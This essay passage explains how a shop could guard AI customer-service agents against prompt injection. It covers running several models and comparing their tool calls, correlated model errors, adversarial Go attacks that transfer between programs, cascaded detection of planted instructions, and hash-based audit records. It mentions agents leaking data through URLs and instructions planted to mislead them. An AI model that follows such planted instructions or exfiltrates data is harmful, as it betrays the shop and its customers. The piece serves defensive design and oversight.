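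*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three forecasts have equal error variance and a pairwise error correlation of r, the error variance of their average is (1 + 2r)/3 times that of a single forecast. Averaging therefore reduces the variance by only 15 percent when r = 0.77, compared with 53 percent when r = 0.2, which is within the human range.

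Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although no public source connects the two. It also found that more accurate models tend to agree more often when both are wrong, so a team that picks the three best models may get less diversity than it expects.

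An operator who compares models' answers most needs to know how often two models make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer by the number on which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each miss 10 of 100 questions, including 6 that both miss, and give the same wrong answer to 4 of those 6. At least one model is wrong on 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 questions, so the measure is 4/14, or 29 percent. On the other 10 questions, the answers differ, so comparing them would reveal a problem.

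The board game Go provides an older example of a deliberate attack that worked on several systems. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It played poorly by normal standards but won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by luring it into blunders. Without further training, it also won a few percent of its games against two other superhuman programs. A human expert who learned the strategy could beat such programs consistently.

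*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) later retrained KataGo against such attacks and also tried a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat every version, mostly with variations on the same strategy, which suggests that a weakness can survive a change of architecture. But the earlier attack had a low success rate against the other two programs, so an attack on a shared weakness can be less reliable on some systems, at least until someone adapts it.

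### Comparing actions instead of text

A monitor that compares models' outputs has to tolerate harmless differences. One model might tell a customer "Your refund is on its way" and another "We have returned $40 to your card." The messages mean the same thing, but a program that compares characters would raise an alarm. The shop could have another model judge whether the texts agree, but that model would read text that the attacker may have influenced.

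Tool calls are easier to compare because they have a fixed format. If all three models propose a $40 refund for order 5521, ordinary code can check that the tool, order number and amount match. The shop can compare only calls that have consequences, such as issuing refunds, sending messages or deleting records. These should include opening web pages, because an agent can leak data by putting it in a URL.

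Models can still disagree about honest requests. Suppose each model chooses the shop's preferred action for 95 percent of honest complaints, independently of the others. All three then choose it for only 0.95³ ≈ 86 percent of complaints, so the monitor could raise an alarm for up to 14 percent. At 1,000 complaints per day, that is up to about 140 false alarms, which would take an employee up to seven hours to check at three minutes each.

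Models that make the same mistakes disagree less often, which reduces this workload. The shop therefore has to trade security against false alarms, because models with very different weaknesses are harder to fool at the same time but will probably also disagree about more honest complaints.

Tasks with several steps make comparison harder because different models, unlike variants of one program, need not take the same steps in the same sequence. One model may look up the order first, while another reads the refund policy. The shop can avoid most of these alarms by letting each model gather information in its own way and comparing only the refunds they propose at the end. It then pays for three complete runs and has to wait for the slowest. Shahriar and colleagues likewise found that, across defenses for agents, stronger protection consistently increased delays and the amount of text that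 models process.

Running a second model only when necessary could cost less, but the first model has to recognize when the second is needed. Bhatti and Vaddina used recorded runs to estimate how well this would work if a second model took over every task in which the first did not flag a planted instruction. Two models never flagged one, and another did so in 2 of 420 runs, so the second model would have handled 94 to 98 percent of tasks. A company using this design would have paid for both models on nearly every task, and its security would have depended almost entirely on the second.

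### Keeping track of which agent acted

Rotation hides which model is running from honest users as well as attackers. A customer who is refused a refund by one model may get it from another by sending the same complaint again. If an agent causes damage, the company needs to know which model acted. Shahriar and colleagues note that dividing work among several agents makes behavior harder to trace to any one of them.

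Auditors may also mistake rotation for fraud, because a company that rotates models without saying so would produce the same evidence as one that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Parikh tested 96 services that offered well-known models through the marketplace OpenRouter, and 92 of them matched the model they advertised. One that claimed to serve Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4. White and colleagues propose similar tests to detect when a provider quietly changes a model.

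The company can avoid this by publishing the list of models it may use. This gives up little secrecy, since attackers can probably identify the models anyway. The company can also give the agent a permanent name and account to use with customers and other companies, so that everyone knows who is responsible even if the model changes.

For each request, the company should keep a private record of the model, its version, the system prompt and the settings. It can later prove that it did not alter the record by using a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data into a short code that is easy to check but practically impossible to reverse. Before the model acts, the company hashes the model's name together with a long random number and sends the result to an auditor. After an incident, it reveals the name and the number, and the auditor checks that they produce the same hash. Without the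 random number, anyone could hash the names of the three models and see which one matches.

This procedure keeps the choice secret while the request is running and lets an auditor check it afterwards. The check shows only what the company committed to, so an auditor who doubts that the named model ran would still need access to the company's servers or a test like Parikh's.
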